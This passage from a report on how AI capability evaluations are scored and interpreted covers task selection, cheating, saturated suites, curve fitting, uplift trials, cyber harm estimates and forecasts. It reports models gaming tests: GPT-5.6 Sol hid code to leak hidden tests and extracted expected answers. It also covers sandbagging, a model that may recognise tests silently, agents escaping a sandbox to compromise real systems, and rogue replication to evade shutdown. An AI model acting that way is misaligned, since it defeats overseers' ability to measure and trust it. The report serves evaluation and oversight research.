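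The new average is fairer, but it is much less certain because half of it depends on four tasks. A common measure of the effective number of tasks is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it falls from 40 to about 14. If the suite had only one intrusion task, the weights would be even more extreme, and if it had none, reweighting could not make up for the gap.

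*Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026), a machine learning paper, deals with the same instability by limiting the weights. It uses

weight = *p*ₜ / (*αp*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*p*ₛ)

where *p*ₜ is the share in the target, *p*ₛ is the share in the sample, and *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that the analyst chooses. No weight can exceed 1/*α*. With *α* = 0.1, the effective number of tasks in the example rises from 14 to 20, but the estimated success rate falls from 50% to 45%. For a danger threshold, this gains stability at the cost of underestimating the model.

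Another approach is to match only a few known totals, as *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) does for predictions on maps. For AI tasks, testers would choose weights that give each topic and each length the right share. With six topics and seven lengths, they would match 13 totals instead of 42 combinations. This is more practical for a suite of a few hundred tasks, but it can miss a combination that matters, such as long intrusion tasks.

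Reweighting the tasks can correct for a difference between the suite and the real work only if tasks within the suite vary in that respect. If a program can score every task in the suite, no set of weights will show how the model does on work that needs human judgement to score.

#### Resampling whole families

To account for related tasks, testers can use the same bootstrap method as ecotoxicologists but draw whole families of tasks instead of single results. METR resamples its roughly 80 families this way, then the tasks within each family and the runs of each task. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that resamples whole groups, so testers don't need to write their own program.

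This clearly improves on resampling single tasks, but it can't add kinds of task that are missing, and it fails when a model has no successes because every new sample also has none. NIST describes an alternative that, like item response theory, estimates task difficulty and model ability together. In NIST's tests, this alternative gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it makes more assumptions. NIST notes that testers can check some of them against the data.

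#### Keeping tasks private

Developers can't train on tasks they have never seen. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets withheld from their developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Outside researchers and specialists can contribute the data, so the tasks might also be more varied than those one team would write.

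Keeping tasks private prevents a model from memorising the answers but does not make the tasks representative. Selecting only the private tasks from an existing suite can make the sample less representative. The HCAST contributor tried this with METR's original data and first estimated that models would reach month-long tasks in 2039. The filter had also removed all the tasks under a minute, which were needed to measure the oldest models. Restoring those tasks moved the estimate to 2030.

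A METR author replied that keeping only 32 of the 170 tasks would make the error bars about 2.3 times wider, and that losing the older models as well would make the error bars on the trend 6.9 times wider. A private suite therefore has to be large and varied from the start.

#### Publishing the selection rules

Testers can keep the tasks private and still publish how they chose them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors state the population, the testing procedure and the decision the result is meant to inform before treating a difference in scores as a difference in capability. For a threshold, it would also help to say where the tasks came from, how many the testers rejected and why.

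Testers should set these rules before they see the results. If they look for faults only in tasks that a model unexpectedly failed, they will remove broken tasks that lowered its score and keep broken tasks that raised it. A developer hoping to stay under a limit has a reason to do the reverse. METR had good reasons for removing 15 tasks, but without a fixed rule an outsider can't check whether it looked equally hard for faults in the tasks it kept.

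Suites will still have to change as models improve. METR ran some models on both the old and new versions of its suite, so readers could see how much the change in tasks affected the results. A developer could do the same before adopting a new suite, then reset its pass mark so that switching suites doesn't by itself change whether a model passes.

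## How much do scoring rules, cheating and test ceilings move the result?

After a model finishes its runs, testers still decide which successes to accept, which tasks to discard as faulty and what curve to fit. In June 2026, one of these choices determined whether a model's 50% time horizon was 11 hours or more than 270 hours.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite before public release, it detected more cheating than it had with any public model on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

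METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find such runs. Several people then review the flagged runs, according to METR's results page. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but for Sol it also tried the alternatives. The last column compares the results with an invented limit of 50 hours.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Against a 50-hour limit |
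|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Below, even at the upper end |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Above, but very uncertain |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – | Above |

The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work.

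Testers want to know how often a model would succeed if it could not cheat, but when it cheats in a run, they can't tell whether it would have succeeded honestly. Suppose a model makes 60 runs on long tasks, succeeding honestly in 20, failing honestly in 10 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 33% if testers count cheating as failure, 67% if they drop the cheating runs, and 83% if they count cheating as success. The rate without cheating could be anywhere from 33% to 83%, depending on how many of those 30 runs would have succeeded honestly.

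Dropping the runs in which the model cheated gives the right answer only if the model cheats equally often when it could have succeeded honestly and when it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, most of the dropped runs would have been failures, and 67% is too high.

Dropping runs can also remove a whole task, if the model cheated on every run of it. METR lost several informative long tasks this way. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, so the long ones largely determine where its curve falls to 50%. Without the lost tasks, the fit could not rule out an implausibly long horizon.

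For a danger threshold, counting cheating as failure is the least cautious of the three treatments, because it gives the lowest possible score. Whether successes achieved by cheating should count depends on the threat. A model that breaks into the scoring software shows some hacking skill, so a team worried about cyberattacks has reason to count the run. The same run is weak evidence of research ability, because a real research problem has no hidden answer to copy.

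METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. From these it concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks. METR did not think Sol could fully automate AI research or that Sol met OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

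The trend is fairly good evidence against the highest figure. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. If horizons double every four months, reaching 270 hours would take about 18 months, and Sol came only four months later. A horizon of 71 hours, which would take about ten months, is harder to dismiss. The benchmark scores are weaker evidence than the trend because they came from OpenAI, whose model METR was judging. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

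### How a few runs or tasks can change the score

Even a small amount of cheating can change the result. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 as cheating. METR reported that marking those 14 runs, fewer than 4% of the total, as failures lowered the 50% horizon by more than a quarter, from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes. It also lowered the upper end of the interval from ten hours to six.

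The rule for scoring cheating also affects some models much more than others. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* describes CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety that gives Claude Opus 5.5 a cheating probability of 11% and Grok 78%. If testers mark all cheating as failure, the difference between two such models' scores partly reflects how often each one cheats.

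METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task can influence those cheating rates. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" sometimes helps. Testers can close the loophole, state the rule clearly and run the task again, which is better than guessing what the model would have done without cheating.

Broken tasks lower a score. METR reviewed failed runs by an earlier version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and identified seven problematic tasks. Some assumed tools that the model did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. Removing all seven raised the horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure highly biased because it had investigated only failures.

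GPT-5's horizon rose by about the same proportion, 28%, so the faulty tasks hardly affected the comparison between the two models. But a three-hour limit would fall between the two estimates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When METR both removed the seven faulty tasks and counted cheating as success, the estimate was 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. These scoring choices nearly doubled the result but did not affect the decision, because the level that worried METR was much higher.

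### When a model runs out of hard tasks

Testers need tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, because the failures show the upper limit of its ability. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the model having solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

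If a model passed every run, the fitted horizon would have no finite value, since a longer horizon would always fit the results better. If it fails only a few long tasks, the horizon is finite but very sensitive to each result. The slope of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's curve gives an idea of how sensitive:

| Success rate on 12-hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 60% | 20 hours |
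| 80% | 65 hours |
| 90% | 174 hours |

With ten such tasks, solving a ninth would multiply the horizon by 2.7. A single faulty task or undetected cheat could have the same effect.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach the range where METR considers its measurements unreliable. METR put its 50% horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take a person 16 hours or longer. A model that completed three of five randomly chosen tasks could have a true success rate from 15% to 95% on tasks of that kind.

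METR says "at least" 16 hours because it does not trust its estimates beyond that point. The true horizon could still be shorter, since the interval extends below 16 hours. A developer with a 12-hour limit should treat Mythos Preview as above it, although METR has not shown this with 95% confidence.

Other suites have the same problem. The *Think Fast* project measures time horizons when models answer without writing out their reasoning. GPT-6 Astra came close to saturating the project's tasks, so *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* gives only a rough range of 8 minutes to 1 hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely.

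#### The composite agent

Before its task suite became saturated, METR tried to find out the highest horizon the suite could measure. In its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation, it used existing results to build a hypothetical "composite" agent that performs as well on each task as whichever real agent did best on it. The composite's 50% horizon was about 10 hours on the full suite of 170 tasks, or 15.6 hours without the suspect tasks.

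METR intended this composite as a lower bound on the longest horizon the suite could legitimately measure. But it is biased upward, because METR chose the luckiest agent on each task after seeing the results, and some of the winning runs may have involved cheating.

Luck alone can have a large effect. If ten agents each have a 20% chance of completing a task and each makes six runs, the highest success rate among them will average about 47%. The composite would therefore look more than twice as reliable on this task as any agent in it. METR did not think anyone could build a real agent that performed nearly as well as the composite with only one attempt per task.

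The composite is still useful for checking a pass mark. If a developer had set the mark at 20 hours on that suite, a model could have reached it only by beating the best previous results, perhaps on tasks that were impossible to complete. A low score on such a test would therefore be poor evidence of safety.

#### Adding longer tasks

METR has since extended its suite and published the update in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an *MIT Technology Review* article.

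Longer tasks raise the test's ceiling but make other errors harder to avoid. Few people will spend weeks on a timed trial, so testers have to estimate the length of more tasks instead of measuring it. Open-ended work also needs human judges. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A model can't pass that task by extracting a hidden answer, but its score depends on what the judges consider useful.

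### How much does the choice of curve matter?

In March 2026, METR published a note on its modelling assumptions by the statistician Alexander Barry, partly because it had just corrected a mistake. Its fitting program had included a penalty on steep slopes, known as regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the penalty lengthened their horizons. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, enough to reduce a 12.5-hour horizon to 10 hours.

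Barry then tried about ten other ways to fit the data. One capped the success rate at 99.5% instead of 100%, to allow for occasional slips on easy tasks. Another used one slope for all models. He also tried curves with thicker tails, which give failures on easy tasks a higher probability, and methods that don't fix the curve's shape in advance, such as a rolling average. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

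#### Errors in the task lengths

Of the sources of uncertainty, Barry felt least sure about errors in the human times. He found that 80% of individual timed attempts were within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are especially likely to be too long, because an overestimate can put a task at the top of the list. This makes the best models look more capable at the 50% level than they are.

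He estimated the size of the effect by adding more random error to the task lengths, measuring how much the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to zero error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. The unadjusted horizons for the last three curves follow from the adjusted horizons and percentage changes in the note.

| Curve | 50% horizon | Adjusted for errors in task lengths |
|---|---|---|
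| Standard logistic curve | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours |
| Success limited to 99.5% | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Weibull curve, from survival analysis | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours |
| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours |

The adjusted figures agree much more closely than the unadjusted ones, but they are all rough. Adding as much error as the data already contained sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. Barry also capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

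ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, observes that METR's average human times leave out people who attempted a task and failed. Taking those attempts into account also raised the horizons, by 28–47%. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%. But if all the times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

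#### Which choices matter most?

Barry ranked task selection as the main source of uncertainty. It often accounts for a factor of 2 in either direction, which the confidence intervals already include. Most of the modelling changes he tried moved the estimates by less than that and kept them within the intervals.

The choice of curve can decide a close case. Opus 4.6 is above a 10-hour limit on the standard curve but below it on the curve with a shared slope. The shared slope is a serious alternative, since it predicted results on unseen task families better than any other method Barry tried. Nguyen and Fithian later found that the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of their 12 measures.

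Most of Barry's alternatives give recent models a lower 50% horizon than METR's standard curve does, so the standard curve is a fairly cautious choice for a danger threshold. METR's standard rule of counting cheating as failure is not cautious. Using a different curve changed the horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5, while counting cheating as success raised Sol's by a factor of at least 24.

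### Can scoring correct for deliberate underperformance?

A model might also deliberately underperform. METR (2026) warned in its February progress report that capable models may do this in evaluations, and said that it had improved its automated monitors for this behavior and for cheating. Such monitors can help testers identify suspicious runs, but rescoring those runs cannot measure an ability that the model never showed.

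Monitors that look for a stated intention to underperform also depend on what the model writes in its reasoning. Apollo Research, which also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested much less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer. Sol may have recognised the tests less often, or recognised them without saying so.

### Publish the decision under each scoring choice

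Developers should publish the threshold decision under each defensible scoring choice, along with the score and its interval. They should list those choices before the runs start, as with the rules for selecting tasks.

If every scoring choice leads to the same decision, the dispute over scoring does not matter for that threshold. If the decisions differ, the developer should treat the model as above the limit until better evidence settles the question. This extends METR's 2024 rule for scores whose interval includes the threshold. With a limit of 10 hours, that rule covers Opus 4.6, because the upper end of its interval is 66 hours. Sol is a harder case with a limit of 50 hours, because the upper end of its interval falls below the limit when cheating counts as failure.

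Each choice of scoring rule needs a justification based on the threat, because with enough rules to choose from, one of them will put almost any model over the limit. For a threshold on AI research ability, a developer could reasonably refuse to count copied answers as successes. That would exclude Sol's score of over 270 hours, but Sol might still have been able to solve some of the same tasks without cheating. To find out, the testers would have to close the loopholes and run those tasks again.

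## Do results on test tasks predict what a model can do in the world?

Inferring harm in the world from a model's score on test tasks takes two steps. The first is to infer how well the model would do on real tasks. The second is to infer how much harm would result, which also depends on how many people attempt an attack and how much damage each successful attack does.

### What a success or a failure proves

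A model that completes a task has the ability to do it, so Barnett and Thiergart treat success as a lower bound on the model's ability, and safeguards must cover at least that level. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have found the right prompt, tools or training. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have brought out a model's full ability, so Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound.

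Their main example is a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With a new scaffold, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several attempts. The increase from 5% to 71% multiplied the odds of success by about 47. Adding the log-odds margin of 2.1 discussed earlier would have raised the success rate from 5% to only 30%.

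A model's failure on a test task can limit the estimated risk of people misusing it if the testers are at least as skilled as attackers at drawing out its abilities. Testers can gain an advantage by using a version of the model without safety training, but they lose it if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. The argument also fails for a model acting on its own, because the model might use abilities that no human knew how to draw out.

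A failure is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability when the test was more likely to reveal it. Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A failure lowers that chance to 9% if the test would reveal the ability 90% of the time, but only to 41% if it would reveal it 30% of the time. So a failure after thorough fine-tuning can be good evidence that the ability is absent, but it is not proof, and testers rarely know how likely their test was to reveal the ability.

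The lower bound has a limit too, because it strictly applies only to the task the model completed.

### Work that passes the test but is not finished

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A program scores each proposed fix by running tests on it. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

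The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had originally accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR divided each model's approval rate by 68% to allow for this inconsistency. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

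METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study also tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025.

Automatic tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that a project's tests may be too strict because they were written to check one particular change, not every valid solution. This was rare in METR's sample. Maintainers looked at failed fixes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work.

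Whether the gap matters for a danger threshold depends on why reviewers reject the work. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of its attempts at 18 software tasks. Researchers reviewed 15 attempts, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. The four passing attempts all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function. An attacker does not need a well-documented exploit, so halving a model's hacking score because maintainers reject half of its fixes would be a mistake.

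Messiness is a better reason to discount test results. METR's test tasks need little background knowledge, which is another difference from real work. Models also do worse on less structured, "messier" tasks, and an attack on a real network is likely to be messy, especially if defenders respond. But METR's results do not show how large a discount a tester should apply for such an attack.

Any discount applied to test results to estimate real-world performance would probably change between generations of models. In early 2025, experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI than without it, although leading models could solve 40–52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. According to METR's February 2026 progress report, newer data suggest that more recent models make developers materially faster.

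### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether models help people do physical laboratory work. The 153 participants had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks, all of them could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off. They received safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work.

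The tasks modelled the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

So few people succeeded in either group that the result doesn't rule out a benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial around success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

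Participants who used the models had better intermediate results. They were ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69% of them completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical one. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes the possibility of no benefit.

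Models seem to help much more with writing about laboratory work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus.

Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap between written tests and laboratory results. Experts write the test questions, but a novice may not know what to ask or may fail to recognise a wrong answer, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. The novices may also have used the models poorly, since 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. But those who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

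The trial is fairly good evidence that scores on written biology tests overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices, but it does not justify a much higher pass mark for current models or for expert users. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do.

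### Agents that reached real systems

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that tests can understate what models do outside them. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal hacking evaluation had escaped their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that other frontier models have since escaped similar tests.

The models succeeded against real systems that nobody had asked them to attack, so the lower-bound argument applies directly. The incidents do not provide a success rate, because nobody had fixed the targets or the number of attempts in advance. But testers now need a better reason to discount a cyber score than the claim that real networks are harder than practice ones.

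CSIS attributes the difference between cybersecurity and biology partly to biology's need for physical materials and laboratories. Hacking happens entirely online, and developers can easily train models on skills that are easy to check. Any discount applied to test results when predicting performance on real tasks should therefore be specific to the domain and the user.

### From real tasks to expected harm

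For the second step, Anterola and colleagues divide a threat into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware, and calculate

expected yearly harm from a pathway = *N* × *P* × *h*

Here *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm per success. They subtract the harm that would occur without AI, add up the differences across pathways, and then multiply the total by a factor for how the developer releases the model. They set this factor at 1 for a public API (which lets customers use the model over the internet), 2 for published weights, and close to 0 for internal use.

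For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year without AI. AI adds 10% more attempts, 60% of the added attempts succeed, and each success costs $4 million:

0.10 × 50,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

The capability score affects only the 60%. The other numbers describe attackers and victims, and an error in any of them changes the result just as much.

This calculation counts only the added attempts. The model might also help existing attackers, whose assumed success rate is 50%. Raising that rate to 60% for the original 50,000 attempts would add another $20 billion.

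### How success multiplies along a chain

The chances of success at each step multiply, as in the pathways discussed earlier. For an attack with ten independent steps, raising the success rate of each step from 90% to 99% raises the success rate of the whole attack from 35% (0.9¹⁰) to 90% (0.99¹⁰).

One independent retry at each step raises that step's chance of success from 90% to 99%. Retrying the whole attack once instead raises the overall chance from 35% to 58%.

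In real attacks, success at one step is often correlated with success at the others, because a poorly defended target is likely to be easy at every step. The table shows ten-step attacks in which each step, considered alone, works on 90% of all targets.

| Targets | No retries | One retry per step |
|---|---|---|
| All equally difficult, steps independent | 35% | 90% |
| Half easy (99% per step), half hard (81% per step) | 51% | 85% |
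| Nine in ten always vulnerable, one in ten never | 90% | 90% |

When success on one step of a task is correlated with success on the others, a single attempt at the whole task is more likely to succeed. Testers who measure each step separately and multiply the rates could therefore report a 35% success rate when the true figure is 51% or even 90%. Correlation also reduces the benefit of retrying.

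Anterola and colleagues avoid this error in principle by defining each rate as conditional on success at the earlier steps, but they acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between stages.

They also have two very different estimates for one chain, an attacker taking control of a company's network. Multiplying the rates for the separate phases, taken from a study of ransomware against smaller companies, gives 8.4%. The second estimate comes from the 32-step simulated attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in six of ten runs, or 60%. The simulation fixes how the attacker first gets in, which may explain part of the difference, but leaving that phase out of the multiplication raises the first estimate only to 14%.

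Anterola and colleagues treat the sevenfold gap as an open question and use 60% in their harm estimate. That is the more cautious choice, but it assumes that success in the simulation carries over fully to real companies.

### The estimate for cyberattacks

For a model as capable as Mythos Preview, the calculation gives $67.9 billion of additional harm a year if anyone can use it through a public API. The result depends heavily on how the developer releases the model:

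| Release | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| Published weights | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | $67.9 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use only | Less than $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with $1 billion, the damage threshold in California's SB 53 definition of a catastrophic risk. To bring the estimate below that threshold, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of the exposure from a public API. The comparison is rough because the law refers to a single incident, while the estimate is a yearly total.

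Phishing, other fraud, common malware and ransomware against smaller companies account for $49.65 billion of that total, or 73%. Attacks on larger companies add $18 billion. The most severe pathways, including attacks on critical infrastructure, add only about $0.25 billion, because Anterola and colleagues assume that few of the additional attempts would succeed.

This makes the total a poor guide to where to set a capability threshold. If the model never completed the simulated attack and the other assumptions stayed the same, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion. With GPT-5.5's two completions in ten runs, it would be $55.9 billion. All three models would be far above the $1 billion reference, although their measured hacking ability differs greatly.

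To reach the lowest pass mark that Anterola and colleagues propose, a model must complete the entire simulated attack within a budget of 100 million tokens. They chose this mark, which does not depend on the dollar figure, because no model released before 2026 had reached it. To avoid relying on one noisy result, they require the lower confidence limit on the completion rate to be above zero. But under the exact method they specify for calculating that limit, a single success always meets this condition, no matter how many runs fail. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true completion rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

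#### Which numbers are assumptions

The main external input is the baseline of $500 billion in global cyber harm a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided this among ten pathways themselves, choosing the number of attempts, success rates and costs so that the pathways add up to the total. They acknowledge that the dominance of phishing and similar crime is therefore a modelling choice. They also chose the number of attempts AI would add, most of the success rates and all the release factors.

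The calculation includes no benefit to defenders. If AI-assisted defence prevented three quarters of the added harm from phishing and the other common attacks, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion. On the other hand, an autonomous AI model might let one attacker make far more attempts than the calculation allows for.

The estimate for a public API stays above $1 billion as baseline harm ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. This is the paper's strongest result, but the calculation varies only the baseline and keeps the assumptions about AI's effect fixed. The result for vetted customers is weaker still, because it depends on release factors that nobody has measured.

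### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological attacks but do not put numbers into it. The number of attempts at sophisticated modern attacks is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these quantities but have no outcomes to check their estimates against. For cybercrime, researchers can at least find some errors by checking estimates against breach reports and other records.

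The formula still helps to identify what testers should measure. If a step already succeeds with probability *p*, help with that step can multiply the whole chain's chance of success by at most 1/*p*, with the other steps unchanged. Suppose planning already succeeds 90% of the time and a practical step succeeds 5% of the time. Help with planning could then multiply the overall chance of success by at most 1.11, compared with 20 for help with the practical step. A very high score on written planning questions may therefore be a poor measure of the risk.

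Anterola and colleagues warn against being too reassured by the difficulty of the practical steps. An attacker may have several ways around a step, so treating it as a single obstacle can understate the chance of success. Laboratory automation and AI design tools may also make these steps easier.

One proposal would set a biological threshold by asking experts how much a model improves the chance of success at each difficult step, then simulating the whole chain of steps many times. A model might reach the threshold if, at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, it at least doubled the chance of success. No published exercise provides such estimates that several companies have validated. Laboratory trials like the one by Hong and colleagues could inform some of the estimates, but to detect a doubling reliably they would need many more participants, or tasks that more novices can complete.

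## How long does a threshold judgement stay valid as models improve?

A test result describes one model on one date. A developer that finds the model below a capability threshold usually then trains a better one, which it may not test for months and may use internally long before release. For this reason, METR argued in a January 2025 post in its *Updates* section that testing models before public release is not an adequate way to manage risk.

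Anyone who says that a model is safely below a threshold is therefore also forecasting that no successor will cross it before the next test. If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the judgement stays valid for

doubling time × log₂(limit / measured horizon)

If the limit is 40 hours, the measured horizon is 10 hours and the doubling time is four months, the judgement stays valid for eight months. The same calculation converts measurement errors into time. In AISI's cyber tests, a small token budget made horizons about seven times too short, which equals about 11 months of progress at this rate. With the same error, the true horizon in the example would be 70 hours, and the developer would have crossed the limit about three months before the test.

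### METR's forecast for OpenAI's models

When METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025, it also considered the models that OpenAI might build next. It looked at the danger that AI systems might speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, and the danger that they might acquire the resources to run without humans and evade shutdown, which METR calls rogue replication. Both could happen inside OpenAI before any release.

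METR judged that "further incremental development" was very unlikely to enable either danger. It defined such development as an improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no important change in the model's design or in what it could access. On METR's old suite, GPT-5's horizon was about 1.5 times o3's. Growth of that size takes just under four months if horizons double every 196 days, and about two and a half months if they double every 131 days.

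A threshold judgement that stays valid up to a permitted amount of model improvement has no expiry date. Someone has to test a new model to find out whether it is within that limit, so the forecast can't be applied to untested models. METR later acknowledged this circularity and said forecasts should depend on inputs such as calendar time or compute.

It did this in November 2025 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The forecast covered the next six months and took four steps:

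1. Resample the time-horizon data many times. From each sample, estimate both the model's horizon and the rate at which the horizons of OpenAI's models had grown over the past years.
2. Assume that OpenAI had reached this horizon 60 days earlier, in case it had been using similar models internally.
3. Extend each sample's growth rate forward from that earlier date.
4. For each future date, take the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

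This gave a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other ways of extending the trend would give horizons below 20 hours, so it used 20 hours as its upper bound.

The worst case is about five times the measured horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. Horizons would have to double about every three months to reach it from the measured value, but only about every six months from the upper end of the interval, so uncertainty about the starting point matters a great deal. METR took the horizon and the growth rate from the same sample each time, which avoided multiplying the worst value of one by the worst value of the other. Doing so would have made the bound too strict, as multiplying separate safety factors does.

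The 60-day shift multiplies the forecast by 1.2 if horizons double every 196 days and by 1.6 if they double every 89 days. METR chose this shift before OpenAI had shared any information on the subject. METR later received confidential information that, in its view, justified the 20-hour bound, but outsiders cannot check this.

Sixty days would be too short for some companies. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises an 11-week METR investigation published in November 2026. One of Anthropic's unreleased models had finished training in July, so the company had a model more than three months ahead of anything the public could use. At a doubling time of 89 days, that lead amounts to a factor of at least 2.1.

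#### Why 20 hours seemed low enough

METR judged that models with a 20-hour horizon would still not pose either danger. In at least some areas, reviewing, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, so a tenfold speed-up would require almost complete automation. METR also expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so models would still fail more than one in five day-long tasks.

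METR had also seen models do worse in practice than on tests. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when they stocked a vending machine or organised a simple party.

This judgement can go out of date even if the forecast of horizons is right. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model in late 2026 reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Taken literally, that figure exceeds METR's tenfold level, but it comes from informal polls and interviews. Anthropic's benchmark scores were also improving only about twice as fast as before, so the figure is weak evidence that researchers had become ten times faster. Still, nobody could safely reuse METR's 2025 reasoning about the limits of AI assistance a year later.

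### Did the forecast hold?

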